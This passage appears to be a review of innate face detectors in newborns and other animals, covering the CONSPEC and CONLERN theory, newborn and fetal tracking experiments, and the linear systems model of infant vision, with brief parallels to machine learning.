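# Innate face and infant-cry detectors, and how they might start social learning in animals and machines

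## What an inborn detector is and what it could do

An inborn detector is neural circuitry that responds to a rough sign of something important, such as a face or a snake, even if the animal has never encountered it before. Newborn humans turn toward face-like patterns within minutes of birth. The review *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reports that domestic chicks and tortoises also favour such patterns soon after hatching, even if they have never seen a face. Nearly every animal probably has some way to detect *conspecifics*, other members of its own species. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, infers this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* from how animals mate, fight, nurse, herd and huddle with their own kind. The inference seems right, but it doesn't establish which sense the animals use or how much learning contributes.

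A gosling has to follow its mother within a day or so of hatching, and a human infant depends on its carers from the first hour, so both must treat their own kind specially before they have learned what their own kind looks like. Genes cannot simply attach this special treatment to the animal's concept of its own kind, because the animal has not yet learned that concept and, as Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, where it will form in the brain is unpredictable. But the cells of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes can wire a crude detector to them, and that detector can get the animal through its first days. It is harder to explain how the animal's later, much richer concept of its own kind inherits the special treatment. The explanation depends on what the detector's output does in the brain.

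### Innate, template and preference

The standard definitions come from *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991). CONSPEC is their name for an inborn device that steers infants toward faces, and CONLERN is a separate device that learns what faces look like. They call an ability *innate* if it arises "without prior specific postnatal input from the environment". They state explicitly that this does not mean genes alone determine it. An innate ability may depend on conditions that every member of the species meets, but not on experiences particular to one individual.

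Chicks show why the qualification is needed. A chick reared in the dark will approach a stuffed hen rather than less lifelike objects, so the preference develops without visual experience. But the chick must be physically active for a time between about 12 and 36 hours after hatching, and Morton and Johnson suggest that this activity may work by raising testosterone. The preference is innate in their sense even though a chick that never moved about might never show it.

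Some biologists have distrusted the word "innate" altogether. Turner describes how Lehrman, a critic of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, argued in the 1950s that the pecking of newly hatched chicks grows out of movements they already make inside the egg. Lehrman objected that calling pecking innate adds nothing to an understanding of how it develops. The objection is fair against anyone who offers "innate" as an explanation, but Morton and Johnson use the word only as a description. They use it to rule out one kind of experience as the cause, and they leave the rest of the development open.

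A *template* is inborn information, however rough, about what a conspecific looks or sounds like. Morton and Johnson thought the human template for faces might be just three high-contrast blobs, placed about where two eyes and a mouth would be, on something of about the right size; even two circles side by side might be enough. The template only has to distinguish a parent's face from the other things an infant commonly sees. The chick's template involves the head and neck of a hen with their features in the correct arrangement, but the head and neck of another species of similar size attract chicks just as well. A "conspecific detector" is thus a detector that evolved because it usually picks out conspecifics, though many other things may also trigger it. Byrnes makes the same point about a hypothetical inborn detector of venomous spiders, which would respond to centipedes and miss a motionless,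 unusually shaped venomous spider.

In infant research, a *preference* for a stimulus means that infants looked at it longer than at another, or turned further to follow it. Experimenters may move a pattern sideways and record how far the eyes and head follow, show one picture at a time and record how long the infant looks, or show two together and compare the looking times. Morton and Johnson say the term should not imply "willful preference or motivated interest", so an infant can show a preference for faces without liking them.

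A preference can also reverse. Infants who have seen one picture many times tend to look longer at a new one, and experimenters use this to test which pictures infants can tell apart. So an infant may look less at a face because faces have become familiar, and an infant who looks equally at two patterns may still be able to distinguish them. Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023), introducing the multi-laboratory study *ManyBabies 5*, concede that researchers don't understand well what determines infants' visual preferences, although much of what psychology claims about the infant mind rests on them.

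### Detecting a face and recognising whose it is

Detecting a face means registering that one is present, while recognising it means registering whose it is. Someone who sees a face in a cloud has made an error of detection. Detection has to ignore the differences between faces that recognition depends on. Kobylkov and Vallortigara distinguish the two by the spatial relations they use. Detection relies on first-order relations, the arrangement that all faces share, with the eyes above the mouth. Telling faces apart relies on second-order relations, the fine details of a particular face. An animal may tell faces apart without identifying individuals, for example by only sorting family from strangers, or possible mates from the rest.

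In chicks, at least, detecting a hen and learning an individual hen use different brain tissue. Morton and Johnson describe experiments in which Johnson and Gabriel Horn surgically damaged a region of the chick's forebrain known as IMHV. Chicks with this damage still developed the general preference for hens, but they did not come to prefer the particular stuffed hen they had been shown. Intact chicks and chicks with damage elsewhere in the forebrain did come to prefer that hen.

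The human evidence is less clear-cut, because some recognition appears very early. In a study by Bushnell, Sai and Mullin, which Morton and Johnson discuss, infants averaging 1.7 days old saw their mother and another woman who had just given birth. Both women kept still and silent, and the experimenters controlled for smell. The infants spent about 60% of the time looking at their mothers. Morton and Johnson suspected that the infants were using hairstyle or the outline of the face, and cited a finding that one-month-olds looked longer at their mothers in full face and half profile but not in full profile. If they were right, this early recognition works quite differently from adult recognition. Good detection does not guarantee good recognition in adults either. Rhesus monkeys are drawn to illusory faces in objects, yet Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that the monkeys are poor at telling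 each other's faces apart.

### Orienting, teaching and reward

Proposals about what a detector's output does often involve four parts of the brain. The *cortex*, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, stores much of what an individual learns about how things look, and in adult humans and monkeys some of its areas respond strongly to faces. The *superior colliculus*, a midbrain structure called the optic tectum in birds and fish, receives signals from the eyes and directs gaze. The *amygdala*, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, helps link sights and sounds to bodily reactions such as alarm. The *hypothalamus*, at the base of the brain, regulates functions such as hunger, growth and reproduction. Byrnes places inborn visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus, inborn drives largely in the hypothalamus, and learning in the cortex and amygdala, although he admits that the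 visual detectors may lie partly in a neighbouring structure.

The simplest thing a detector can do is direct attention. When a spider runs across the wall, the detector sends an *orienting signal* that turns a reader's eyes, head or body toward it. In Byrnes's account, the signal also shifts the reader's thoughts from the book to the spider. Orienting can influence learning even if the detector isn't connected to any learning system, because it changes what the animal sees. An infant whose eyes keep turning to faces will see many of them, and a general-purpose learning system will learn faces well from that experience. Morton and Johnson regarded this as perhaps the simplest account of the human case.

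A detector can also train another circuit. The reader who looked up at the spider may later shiver at the word "spider", or at the corner of the basement where spiders gather, although no inborn detector could respond to a word or a basement. Byrnes's explanation is that a second circuit has learned to predict the inborn reaction. The detector's output here is a *teaching signal*, which supplies the label or error from which the second circuit learns. In the textbook version of such learning, the circuit receives a pattern of activity x and produces an output ŷ = w·x, where w stands for its adjustable connection strengths. The detector supplies the label y, perhaps 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not. The connections then change by

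Δw = η(y − ŷ)x,

where η is the learning rate. The error y − ŷ shrinks as the circuit improves, and the trained circuit can respond to anything whose pattern of activity resembles those that came with the label.

If the learning rate η never changed, every face the crude detector missed would train the second circuit to respond as if no face were there, and the circuit would tend to copy the detector's mistakes. Learning at the wrong moment also causes errors. Byrnes imagines a person daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Unless attention moves to the spider before the connections change, the person learns to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. He therefore proposes that the brainstem and hypothalamus control both what the cortex attends to and when the second circuit learns. Morton and Johnson had earlier considered a simpler arrangement, in which the detector only sends a "learn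 now" signal whenever something face-like is present, and another in which it acts as a filter, letting only face-like input reach the learner. Experiments on chicks count against the filter, since chicks that already lean toward hens can still learn the look of an artificial object.

*Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018) describes a program that gets a teaching signal of this kind from a simple built-in detector of "mover" events, roughly, occasions when one thing sets another in motion. The program learns to find human hands from unlabelled video, which it does not learn to do without some such built-in bias. The paper also proposes that mover events could teach a program to judge where a person is looking, a skill that infants begin to show at three to six months and that depends on subtle cues from the head and eyes.

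A detector's output can, finally, serve as reward. Food in the mouth of a hungry person does more than attract attention or label an experience: it makes the person more likely to do again whatever led to the food. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, points to a population of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger and by starting to reward the cortex for getting food, while also reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He likens the brain's inborn rewards to the reward function in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program acts and receives a number, the reward r. It gradually adjusts its choices so as to increase the expected total

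r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

in which γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A label specifies what the output should have been, whereas a reward only scores what the learner did, and the learner has to find out for itself whether something else would have scored better. Because the total includes future rewards, the learner also comes to value steps that pay nothing now and lead to reward later.

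One detector can have several of these effects at once. Byrnes's sketch of *filial imprinting*, the process by which a young bird comes to follow an object it saw early in life, combines teaching with reward. He proposes that a crude detector in the gosling's optic tectum fires at anything roughly mother-like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Each firing trains a second circuit to respond to whatever is in view. Training then stops permanently, and the second circuit's output starts to feed a reward for being near the imprinted object and looking at it. Byrnes says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether goslings work this way, so the sketch shows little more than that the combination could work.

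These differences predict different behaviour. An infant with only an orienting signal will turn when a face appears but do nothing to make one appear, whereas an infant that finds faces rewarding will repeat whatever brought the face. To test for reward, an experimenter has to make the sight of something depend on an arbitrary act and see whether the animal learns the act. Morton and Johnson recount such a test on chicks. Bolhuis and Johnson let one group press a pedal to see an illuminated red box, while each chick in a second group saw the box only when a partner in the first group earned it. Seeing the box rewarded pressing, but both groups ended up preferring the box equally, so earning the sight of it added nothing to imprinting. In an earlier experiment, Bateson and Reese found that chicks already imprinted on a box learned to press for it no faster than chicks that were not.

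These results show that seeing a conspicuous object can reward a chick even before imprinting. But a glowing box looks nothing like a hen, so the results don't establish that the inborn preference for hens produces reward.

There is even less evidence for human newborns. Most newborn experiments measure how far infants turn or how long they look, which tells us only about orienting. Infants who turn toward a face-like pattern minutes after birth have had almost no time for reward to strengthen that movement, so it is much more likely to be an unlearned orienting response. It does not establish that the detector also trains some other circuit, or that the infant would act to bring a face back. Morton and Johnson concluded only that newborns follow face-like patterns further than others, and allowed that newborns may have no idea what a face means. They found nothing in the infant data to settle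 whether the detector acts on learning directly or merely turns the infant's eyes toward faces.

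## Newborn looking experiments and the two-process theory

Most developmental psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s believed that infants need about two months to learn to tell faces from other patterns. Young infants' eyesight seemed too poor for them to learn faster. At normal viewing distance, a one-month-old can make out little of a face beyond the hairline and some vague dark areas around the eyes and mouth, and infants of that age tend to look at the edge of a still picture rather than its interior. Several laboratories had also found that one-month-olds looked as long at a drawing with scrambled features as at a drawing of a face. When Morton and Johnson argued in 1991 that newborns already have some information about faces, a referee congratulated them on their "temerity" in supporting an idea that most of the field had rejected for nearly 20 years.

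Their case rests on experiments in which the infant has to keep turning to hold a moving pattern in view.

### Following a face in the first hour of life

Goren, Sarty and Wu published the first of these experiments in 1975, on newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The experimenters moved a drawn face, faces with scrambled features and a blank head outline in front of each infant, and measured how far the infant's eyes and head turned to follow. The infants followed the face furthest. They could have seen little of any real face by then, because the delivery staff and the experimenters wore partial face masks. Psychologists largely ignored the result. Morton and Johnson suspected this was because nobody knew how to reconcile a preference at birth with the lack of one at a month.

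Maurer and Young repeated the experiment in 1983 and confirmed part of it. Newborns' eyes followed the face further than a severely scrambled face, but no further than a moderately scrambled one, and their head turns showed no preference. Morton and Johnson pointed out that the moderately scrambled face still had its eyebrows in place and its mouth in the middle below them, so it may have looked enough like a face to attract the infants. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and a template this loose could be used to explain away a failure to prefer the face over almost any mildly scrambled one.

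Johnson and Morton, with two colleagues, then repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They tested 24 healthy newborns within an hour of birth, at a mean age of 37 minutes. They showed each infant three flat white shapes about the size of a head. One had the black features of a face, one had scrambled features, and one was blank. The infant lay on its back on the experimenter's lap beneath a large protractor, its head lined up with the zero mark. The experimenter held a shape about 20 centimetres from the infant's face, waited until the infant looked at it, and then moved it to one side along the arc of the protractor at about 5 degrees per second. If the infant's eyes or head turned more than 60 degrees, she moved on to the other side. If not, she tried again, up to seven times. An infant's score for each shape was the average of its largest turn to the left and its largest turn to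 the right, so the highest possible score was 90 degrees.

The experimenter did not know which shape she was holding, because she shuffled them beforehand and saw only their identical, unmarked backs. Two observers later measured the turns from videotape without knowing the purpose of the study or which pattern the infant had seen, and their measurements agreed well (concordance 0.87). These precautions make it unlikely that anyone's expectations produced the result.

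On average, the infants' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 degrees and the blank shape for 21 degrees. All the differences were statistically significant, and head turns showed the same order. Having any features to look at accounted for 19 of the 27 degrees between the face and the blank shape, and the arrangement of the features accounted for the other 8. The scoring may have understated the effect of arrangement, because a shape that failed to draw a large turn at first got more attempts.

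The same group tested another 41 newborns, aged 15 to 69 minutes. The infants again followed the face further with their eyes than they followed a drawing with its features in the wrong places or three squares arranged like an upside-down face. This time, how far they turned their heads did not differ between the patterns. The eye-movement result therefore held up in three samples after the original one, while the head-turning result appeared in only some samples.

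Morton and Johnson could not entirely rule out that an infant might learn about faces in half an hour. But if learning produced the preference, older newborns should show more of it. Among the 41 infants, the older ones showed slightly less (a correlation of −0.20, which could easily be chance). Among 20 infants tested on their second day, the older ones showed clearly less (−0.50). The samples are small, but both correlations are in the opposite direction from what learning should produce.

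Later evidence has weakened another of their arguments. They cited a report that newborns imitate the facial movements of the first person they see, which suggested that infants know something about faces before they have had time to learn it. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2015), a later revision of the theory, cites a review by Ray and Heyes of every study of newborn imitation. Of the 18 gestures tested, infants reliably copied only one, sticking out the tongue, and they may do that whenever something excites them.

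### A preference that seems to disappear

The null results at one month were as solid as the results at birth. Johnson, Morton and colleagues checked them with a looking task that Maurer and Barrera had used in 1981. The infant sat on its mother's lap about 90 centimetres from a screen. The experimenter caught the infant's attention, then showed one picture until the infant looked away. The researchers measured how long the infant looked. The four pictures were a face, three blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth, a head with intact features in the wrong places, and a symmetrical jumble of pieces of features.

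Fourteen infants with a mean age of 5 weeks looked at each of the four pictures for about 20 seconds. Fifteen 10-week-olds looked longest at the face. Fifteen 19-week-olds showed the reverse, and 12 of them looked at the face less than at any other picture.

If we leave aside the 19-week-olds for now, infants seemed to prefer faces at birth, have no preference at 5 weeks, and prefer faces again at 10 weeks. Neither steady learning nor the steady maturing of one part of the brain can explain this pattern. Morton and Johnson saw three possible explanations. A single mechanism might fade after birth and then recover. A single mechanism might work throughout, but the looking task might be a less sensitive test of it than tracking and so have missed the 5-week-olds' preference. Or there might be two mechanisms, an early one that drives tracking and then fades, and a later one that drives looking.

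Nobody had yet given older infants a tracking task, and the three explanations predict different results. Since older infants are awkward to test on their backs, Morton and Johnson describe a setup in which the picture stayed still and the infant moved. The infant sat on the lap of a trained holder in a chair facing the screen. One of the same four pictures appeared, and after five seconds a motor began to rotate the chair slowly through 90 degrees. To keep the picture in view, the infant had to turn its eyes and head farther and farther. A judge who did not know which picture was showing determined from videotape when the infant stopped looking.

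Thirty-eight 5-week-olds kept the face in view longer than each of the other three pictures. The 10-week-olds and 19-week-olds showed no preference. The table compares these results with the predictions.

| Explanation | Tracking at 5 weeks | Tracking at 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism that fades and recovers | No preference | Prefers the face |
| One mechanism, with tracking the more sensitive test | Prefers the face | Prefers the face |
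| Two mechanisms | Depends on when the early one fades | No preference |
| What the infants did | Preferred the face | No preference |

A single mechanism that fades and recovers doesn't explain the results at either 5 or 10 weeks. A difference in sensitivity between the tracking and looking tests explains the results at 5 weeks but not at 10 weeks, when infants showed a preference in the supposedly less sensitive test and none in the other. The remaining explanation is that there are two mechanisms. The sensitivity explanation could still hold if tracking were the better test for newborns and looking the better test for older infants, but Morton and Johnson reply that this would require two separate routes from the preference to behaviour, which is close to what they propose.

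The reasoning is good, but the data supporting it are limited. The overall effect among the 5-week-olds only just reached significance (p = 0.043). The case against a difference in sensitivity depends on a null result in older infants, who were tested in smaller groups, apparently 21 at each age. Perhaps 10-week-olds can easily keep any picture in view while a chair turns slowly, in which case the task would be a poor measure of their preferences. When the researchers divided the 5-week-olds by age, the 21 infants aged 23 to 30 days tracked the face further than two of the other three pictures, while the 17 aged 34 to 43 days showed no significant preference. Morton and Johnson took this as a sign that the early mechanism fades between four and six weeks, but groups this small provide only weak evidence for that.

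"Tracking" may also be the wrong name for what newborns do, because they cannot follow a moving object smoothly. Their gaze stays still until the object has drifted about 10 degrees to the side, then jumps to it and stops again. Morton and Johnson therefore thought that the early mechanism turns the eyes toward things at the edge of vision, whether or not those things move. This would help explain some conflicting results with still pictures. In 1987 Kleiner found that newborns preferred a drawn face when the pictures in each pair were about 50 degrees apart. Twenty years earlier, Hershenson, Kessen and Munsinger had found no such preference with pictures about 30 degrees apart. Both distances are reconstructed from other descriptions of the apparatus, and Morton and Johnson called their conclusion provisional.

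### CONSPEC and CONLERN

Morton and Johnson borrowed the idea of two mechanisms from work on imprinting in chicks and gave the mechanisms names that could apply to any species. One of them, CONSPEC, is defined as a unit of mental architecture that contains innate structural information about what conspecifics look like, meaning how the elements of a pattern are arranged relative to one another. It may need some general stimulation before it starts to work. The definition doesn't specify what CONSPEC does with this information, which could control what the animal approaches, attends to or looks at.

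CONLERN is "a system that acquires and retains specific information about the visual characteristics of conspecifics". Many kinds of learning system could do this, and Morton and Johnson assumed that in humans an ordinary one does. As support, they cited Diamond and Carey's finding that dog-show judges with at least ten years' experience of a breed were unusually bad at recognising upside-down dogs, but only of breeds they knew well. People have the same difficulty with upside-down faces, which some psychologists had taken as evidence of a special face system. Some of what looks special about face recognition may result from practice.

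According to the theory, CONSPEC makes infants turn toward faces at the edge of their vision for about the first month. It has no effect on a task with one picture straight ahead, which is why 5-week-olds show no preference there. CONLERN is already learning about faces during this time, but it does not yet influence where the infant looks. During the second or third month, the cortex takes over control of looking and suppresses the older pathways that CONSPEC depends on, so infants no longer track faces better than other patterns. By about eight weeks, CONLERN has learned enough to produce a preference for faces in the straight-ahead task. After CONSPEC's influence declines and before CONLERN's takes effect, an infant may show no preference in either task.

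On this account, infants have learned so much about faces through CONLERN by five months that a still black-and-white drawing of one bores them. That would explain why the 19-week-olds looked at the face least. The account also predicts that a more lifelike face would interest them again. Johnson, Morton and colleagues showed 5-month-olds the same sorts of drawings with the features either still or shifting slightly every second. The infants had no preference among the still drawings, but among the moving ones they looked longest at the face. Total looking time was the same for moving and still drawings, so movement did not make the drawings more interesting in general.

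Infants' turning toward sounds shows a similar dip. Muir and colleagues tested how often infants turned toward a voice or a rattle over the first four months. The rate fell from nearly 100% at birth to 40% at 80 to 100 days, then climbed back to nearly 100% at 120 days. Dodwell argued in 1983 that the later turning is a different behaviour, because it takes about half as long to begin and looks like a search for the source. He too proposed that an early mechanism gives way to a later one controlled by the cortex. If he was right, the rise and fall of face tracking may be one case of a general change in how infants control their attention. That would make the timetable more believable, but the dip alone would not be evidence of anything specific to faces.

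The dip counts against one simple alternative, in which CONSPEC and CONLERN are the same device and learning gradually sharpens the inborn template. Morton and Johnson saw no reason for performance to get worse partway through such a process. The early preference for the mother's face that Bushnell, Sai and Mullin found was harder for them to explain. If what CONLERN learns has no influence on looking until about eight weeks, infants less than two days old should have shown no such preference. Morton and Johnson answered that if the finding held up, they would have to divide CONLERN into subtypes, some that learn what faces have in common and others that learn how they differ. This would preserve the distinction between inborn information and learning, but not the claim that learning has no influence on looking for the first two months.

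### The 2015 revision

Johnson and colleagues kept the two processes but changed the description of both, making the claim about newborns more modest. They describe the prevailing view as being that newborns have one or more visual biases that are enough to make them look at faces in their normal surroundings. Researchers still disagree about which features of a face trigger these biases. The new claim is easier to defend than the original claim that infants have information about the structure of faces, but it is less interesting because a bias could fit it without containing anything specific to faces.

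Johnson and colleagues also argue that the early mechanism keeps working throughout life. In the original theory it faded in the second month, and researchers had since assumed that in adults it was either inactive or had only indirect effects. But adults, much like newborns, turn their eyes toward an upright face-like pattern faster than toward one that is inverted or has light and dark reversed. In natural scenes, adults' eyes can start moving toward a face after only 100 to 110 milliseconds, which Johnson and colleagues consider too fast for the face-processing areas of the cortex. On the revised view, the mechanism also picks out faces looking straight at the viewer.

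This does not fit easily with the rotating-chair result. If the mechanism never stops working, something else must have taken control of the 10-week-olds' heads and eyes, since they showed no preference. That is consistent with the original theory, in which the cortex suppresses the early pathway. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a preference in an older child or adult can now be attributed to the old mechanism, and the absence of one to suppression.

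Accounts of CONLERN have shifted from what it does to how it develops. Johnson and colleagues now call it a "domain-relevant" system, meaning that some areas of the cortex are suited to processing faces from the start but specialise in them only through experience. Brain imaging of children suggests that these areas do not reach their adult organisation until after the age of ten.

The most important change is in how the two processes interact. In the simplest version of the 1991 theory, CONSPEC affected learning only by turning the infant's eyes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the early pathway may also activate parts of the cortex directly, and that its connections may partly determine which areas end up handling faces and other social information. A detector that did this would influence which parts of the cortex learn, as well as what the infant sees. There are signs that the relevant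 areas become active over the first few days of life, which fits the proposal, but they might become active simply because the infant has started looking at people.

### How strong the preference is

The early experiments used a few dozen infants at most and measured looking in degrees of turning, which are hard to compare with other measures. For *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 newborns at a hospital in Cambridge, England, and got usable data from 130, with a mean age of 33 hours. Most of the rest were not awake or attentive enough at the right time. Each infant sat on a parent's lap 20 centimetres from a laptop and watched a silent 70-second video. On one side of the screen a young woman moved her head and smiled, and on the other side a row of hanging balls knocked against one another in a Newton's cradle. Three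 people who did not know the infant's sex, or which side the face was on, timed the infant's looks from a recording.

On average, the infants spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face. The effect size, d, was 0.26, so the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split. If the percentages roughly followed a bell curve, about six in ten infants looked longer at the face than at the toy.

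The average combines girls, who spent 58.5% of their looking time on the face, with boys, who spent 51.2%, close to chance. Khan and colleagues designed the study around this comparison because an earlier Cambridge study of 102 newborns had reported a similar difference. The difference was moderate (d = 0.40, p = 0.023) and appeared in the share of looking time spent on the face, but not in the number of seconds. A meta-analysis of 20 other experiments with infants in their first month found no significant sex difference, although it had little power to detect a modest one. A preference that nearly vanishes in half of a sample this large cannot be very strong, at least in this kind of test, but it would be premature to conclude that newborn boys have no preference for faces.

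In some ways this was a poor test of the theory. Khan and colleagues matched the face and the cradle for size and overall speed of movement, but deliberately left them different in most other respects. The result therefore measures how strongly one face attracted infants compared with one toy, and a different toy might have given a different figure. Infants aged 33 hours have also seen plenty of faces, so the test measures the strength of the preference at that age but provides little evidence about its origin. The original experiments were better designed to isolate the effect of how facial features are arranged.

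Those experiments do not suggest an overwhelming attraction either. The infants turned eight degrees farther for the face than for the scrambled face, which is a fifth more. Morton and Johnson never claimed that newborns prefer faces to everything, and they mention that a checkerboard designed to be as visible as possible to a newborn drew far more turning than their drawing of a face.

A weak bias toward faces might be enough to support learning, because an infant makes many eye movements in its first weeks and a slight preference in each would add up to a lot of extra experience with faces. But the people who feed and comfort an infant put their faces in front of it many times a day, whatever it prefers. The weaker the bias, the more likely it is that an infant without one would see nearly as many faces and learn them nearly as well. We cannot tell from looking times at birth how much difference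 the bias makes.

### Before birth

Even a nine-minute-old infant has had time to look around, so its preference for face-like patterns could come from rapid learning after birth. Finding the same preference in a fetus would rule out that explanation for the fetus's preference.

Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, shone three red dots, arranged like two eyes above a mouth or upside down, through the abdomens of women in the last third of pregnancy. The science blogger Neuroskeptic explains in *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?* that the dots moved near the edge of the fetus's field of view because a fetus probably sees better there than in the centre. Ultrasound showed that the fetuses turned their heads toward the upright pattern more often than toward the inverted one. The researchers later corrected means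 and standard deviations that were wrong because of an error in a table, and reported that the effect ran in the same direction and was statistically stronger. In 2020, Reissland and colleagues reported a similar result from nine fetuses.

*At First Sight* (2025), by Ronga, Poles and colleagues in Turin, cites Valenza and colleagues' 1996 paper among the evidence that newborns look more at upright face-like patterns than at inverted ones. The team wanted to find out when in pregnancy this preference begins. Fetuses have little room to turn their heads late in pregnancy, so the team watched their eyes. An experimenter moved three red lights in an upright or inverted pattern by hand across the mother's abdomen, showing each pattern five times for five seconds. Four doctors who did not know which pattern was showing examined the ultrasound recordings for movements of the lens, and a trial counted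 only if at least three agreed.

In 17 fetuses at about 37 weeks, the lens moved in 66% of trials with the upright pattern and 52% with the inverted one, a difference of less than one movement over five trials. The team then compared 26 fetuses at about 26, 31 and 37 weeks. Across all ages the figures were 52% and 36%, and the gap did not differ significantly between ages. At 26 weeks, fetuses with a larger thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, showed a bigger gap. That correlation comes from nine fetuses and did not appear at the other ages.

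The samples were small. The team recruited 60 women but excluded 26 of the fetuses, mostly because they were inactive, moved too much or did not show up clearly on the scan. Nine remained at 26 weeks and eight at 31 weeks. The 37-week comparison also includes measurements from the first experiment, so only the 17 younger fetuses provide a fresh test. The doctors recorded whether the lens moved but not in which direction, so more movement might mean that a fetus was following the lights, or only that something had roused it. In a summary published by the International Congress of Infant Studies, the team also acknowledge that they did not compare the face-like pattern with other patterns that have more in the upper half.

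The most serious doubt is about what the fetus can see. Reid and Dunn suggested in 2021 that moving or flickering light may change in shape and brightness on its way to the fetus, because the abdominal wall is uneven. Ronga and colleagues use this to explain why steady lights produced more lens movements than flashing ones, but they also swept the steady lights across the abdomen, so the same problem should affect those lights too. Tissue also scatters light. The lights were 15 millimetres apart, and the tissue between the mother's skin and the inside of the womb averaged about 32 millimetres thick and reached 68 in one case. Through that much tissue, three small dots may well have merged into a single red glow, which would look the same whichever way up the dots were.

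If that happened, the fetuses must have been responding to something other than the pattern. The experimenter who moved the lights did not know the purpose of the study but did know which way up they were, and could have unintentionally moved them slightly differently depending on their orientation. The newborn experiments are still much better evidence, because the infant had a clear view of the pattern and the person moving it did not know which pattern she held.

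## Which features of a face newborns respond to

A drawing of a face has the eyes and mouth in the right places, but it also has more dark marks in its upper half than a scrambled face and may differ in how much contrast a newborn can see. The infants who followed a face farther than other patterns in their first hour could have been responding to any of these differences. There are four competing explanations for the attraction, and each predicts that different changes to the drawing would remove it.

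In Morton and Johnson's *template* account, infants turn toward anything that fits an inborn pattern of perhaps three dark blobs. If they are right, moving the blobs out of place should remove the attraction, even if the rest of the drawing stays the same.

According to the *general-sensitivity* account, infants look at whatever their immature eyes see best, and faces happen to have large features with strong contrast. Any pattern that is equally easy to see should attract them equally.

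According to the *top-heavy* account, newborns are drawn to faces because they prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half than in the lower. If so, such a pattern should attract them even if it looks nothing like a face, and they should not prefer a face to other top-heavy patterns.

The *rapid-learning* account holds that infants favour faces because they have seen some since birth. If so, the preference should grow with experience and be strongest for the kinds of faces the infant has seen.

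### What a newborn can see

The general-sensitivity account has a precise mathematical form, the *linear systems model*, which Banks, Salapatek and others developed in the early 1980s. It relies on the fact that adding together enough striped patterns, each shading smoothly from light to dark and back, can reproduce any black-and-white picture. Wide stripes supply the coarse layout and narrow stripes supply the detail. The Fourier transform computes which stripes a picture contains:

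F(u,v) = A(u,v) e^(iφ(u,v)).

Here u and v specify the width and orientation of a set of stripes, the amplitude A is their contrast, and the phase φ is how far they are shifted to one side. Amplitudes describe how much contrast a picture has at each scale, and phases determine where the light and dark parts fall. Turning a picture upside down changes the phases but not the amplitudes.

The model discards the phases. It combines the amplitudes for all orientations into A(f), the contrast at each spatial frequency f, which is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. It then filters them by the newborn's contrast sensitivity S(f), the reciprocal of the faintest contrast the infant can detect at that frequency:

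V(f) = A(f) · S(f).

If V is below 1, the infant cannot see the stripes. The further V rises above 1, the more they should attract the infant's gaze. Morton and Johnson explain that newborns are most sensitive between about 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per degree and see almost nothing above 2, so they see mainly big, bold features. The model predicts quite accurately how long young infants look at checks, stripes and bull's-eyes. It also explains why Morton and Johnson's checkerboard attracted newborns more than a face did, since its squares put most of the contrast at the frequencies newborns see best.

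In 1987 Kleiner tested whether the model also applies to faces, using 48 newborns with an average age of 1.7 days. She split a drawn face and a lattice pattern into amplitudes and phases, then made two hybrids by combining the amplitudes of each with the phases of the other. She showed the infants pairs of pictures for 10 seconds and compared how long they looked at each.

| Pair of pictures | Prediction of the linear systems model | What the newborns did |
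|---|---|---|
| Face amplitudes with lattice phases, or the lattice | Prefer the face amplitudes | Preferred the face amplitudes |
| Face amplitudes with lattice phases, or lattice amplitudes with face phases | Prefer the face amplitudes | Preferred the face amplitudes |
| Lattice amplitudes with face phases, or the lattice | No preference | No preference |
| The face, or face amplitudes with lattice phases | No preference | Looked at the face 69% of the time |

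The last result contradicts the model, because the two pictures had identical amplitudes and should have been equally attractive. Morton and Johnson concluded that newborns have some information about how the features of a face are arranged. To explain why the face's phases made no difference when combined with the lattice's amplitudes, they suggested that the newborn's template is too simple to pick out the face in that hybrid. Kleiner and Banks found that 8-week-olds did prefer that hybrid to the lattice. They also preferred it to the other hybrid, reversing the newborns' choice.

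Kleiner instead proposed, in a revised theory, that infants first compare two patterns for visibility, and that the arrangement of the features matters only if visibility is equal. Umilta, Simion and Valenza, in *Newborn's Preference for Faces* (1996), tested this on infants between one and six days old. Twenty infants looked at three black squares arranged like a face for an average of 55.6 seconds, and at the same squares upside down for 32.8 seconds. Another test showed 11 infants two upside-down patterns, and the infants looked much longer at the one whose squares had stripes of a width that newborns see well (54.1 seconds against 23.4). Finally, 15 infants saw plain squares in the face-like arrangement and the more visible striped squares upside down. They looked longer at the face-like pattern (79.5 seconds against 49.1), although under Kleiner's theory they should have preferred the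 stripes.

These results also resolved a problem with the template account. The 41 newborns whom Morton and Johnson's group had tested within about an hour of birth didn't follow upright squares significantly farther than upside-down ones, though they should have if three blobs were enough.

The *binocular correlation model*, a later extension of the linear systems model, adds a second eye. It predicts that infants look at things that produce closely matching images in both eyes, and a face does this partly because its eyes are spaced much like the infant's own. When the model's developers ran it on a humanoid robot, the robot favoured face-like patterns without any stored information about faces. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, consider it the best model of newborns' preferences so far, but they acknowledge that it does not reproduce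 newborns' preference for upright patterns over inverted ones. This is a serious gap because the older model could not explain that preference either, since inverting a pattern leaves its amplitudes unchanged. Reynolds and Roth suggest adding a bias toward the upper part of the visual field.

### More in the upper half

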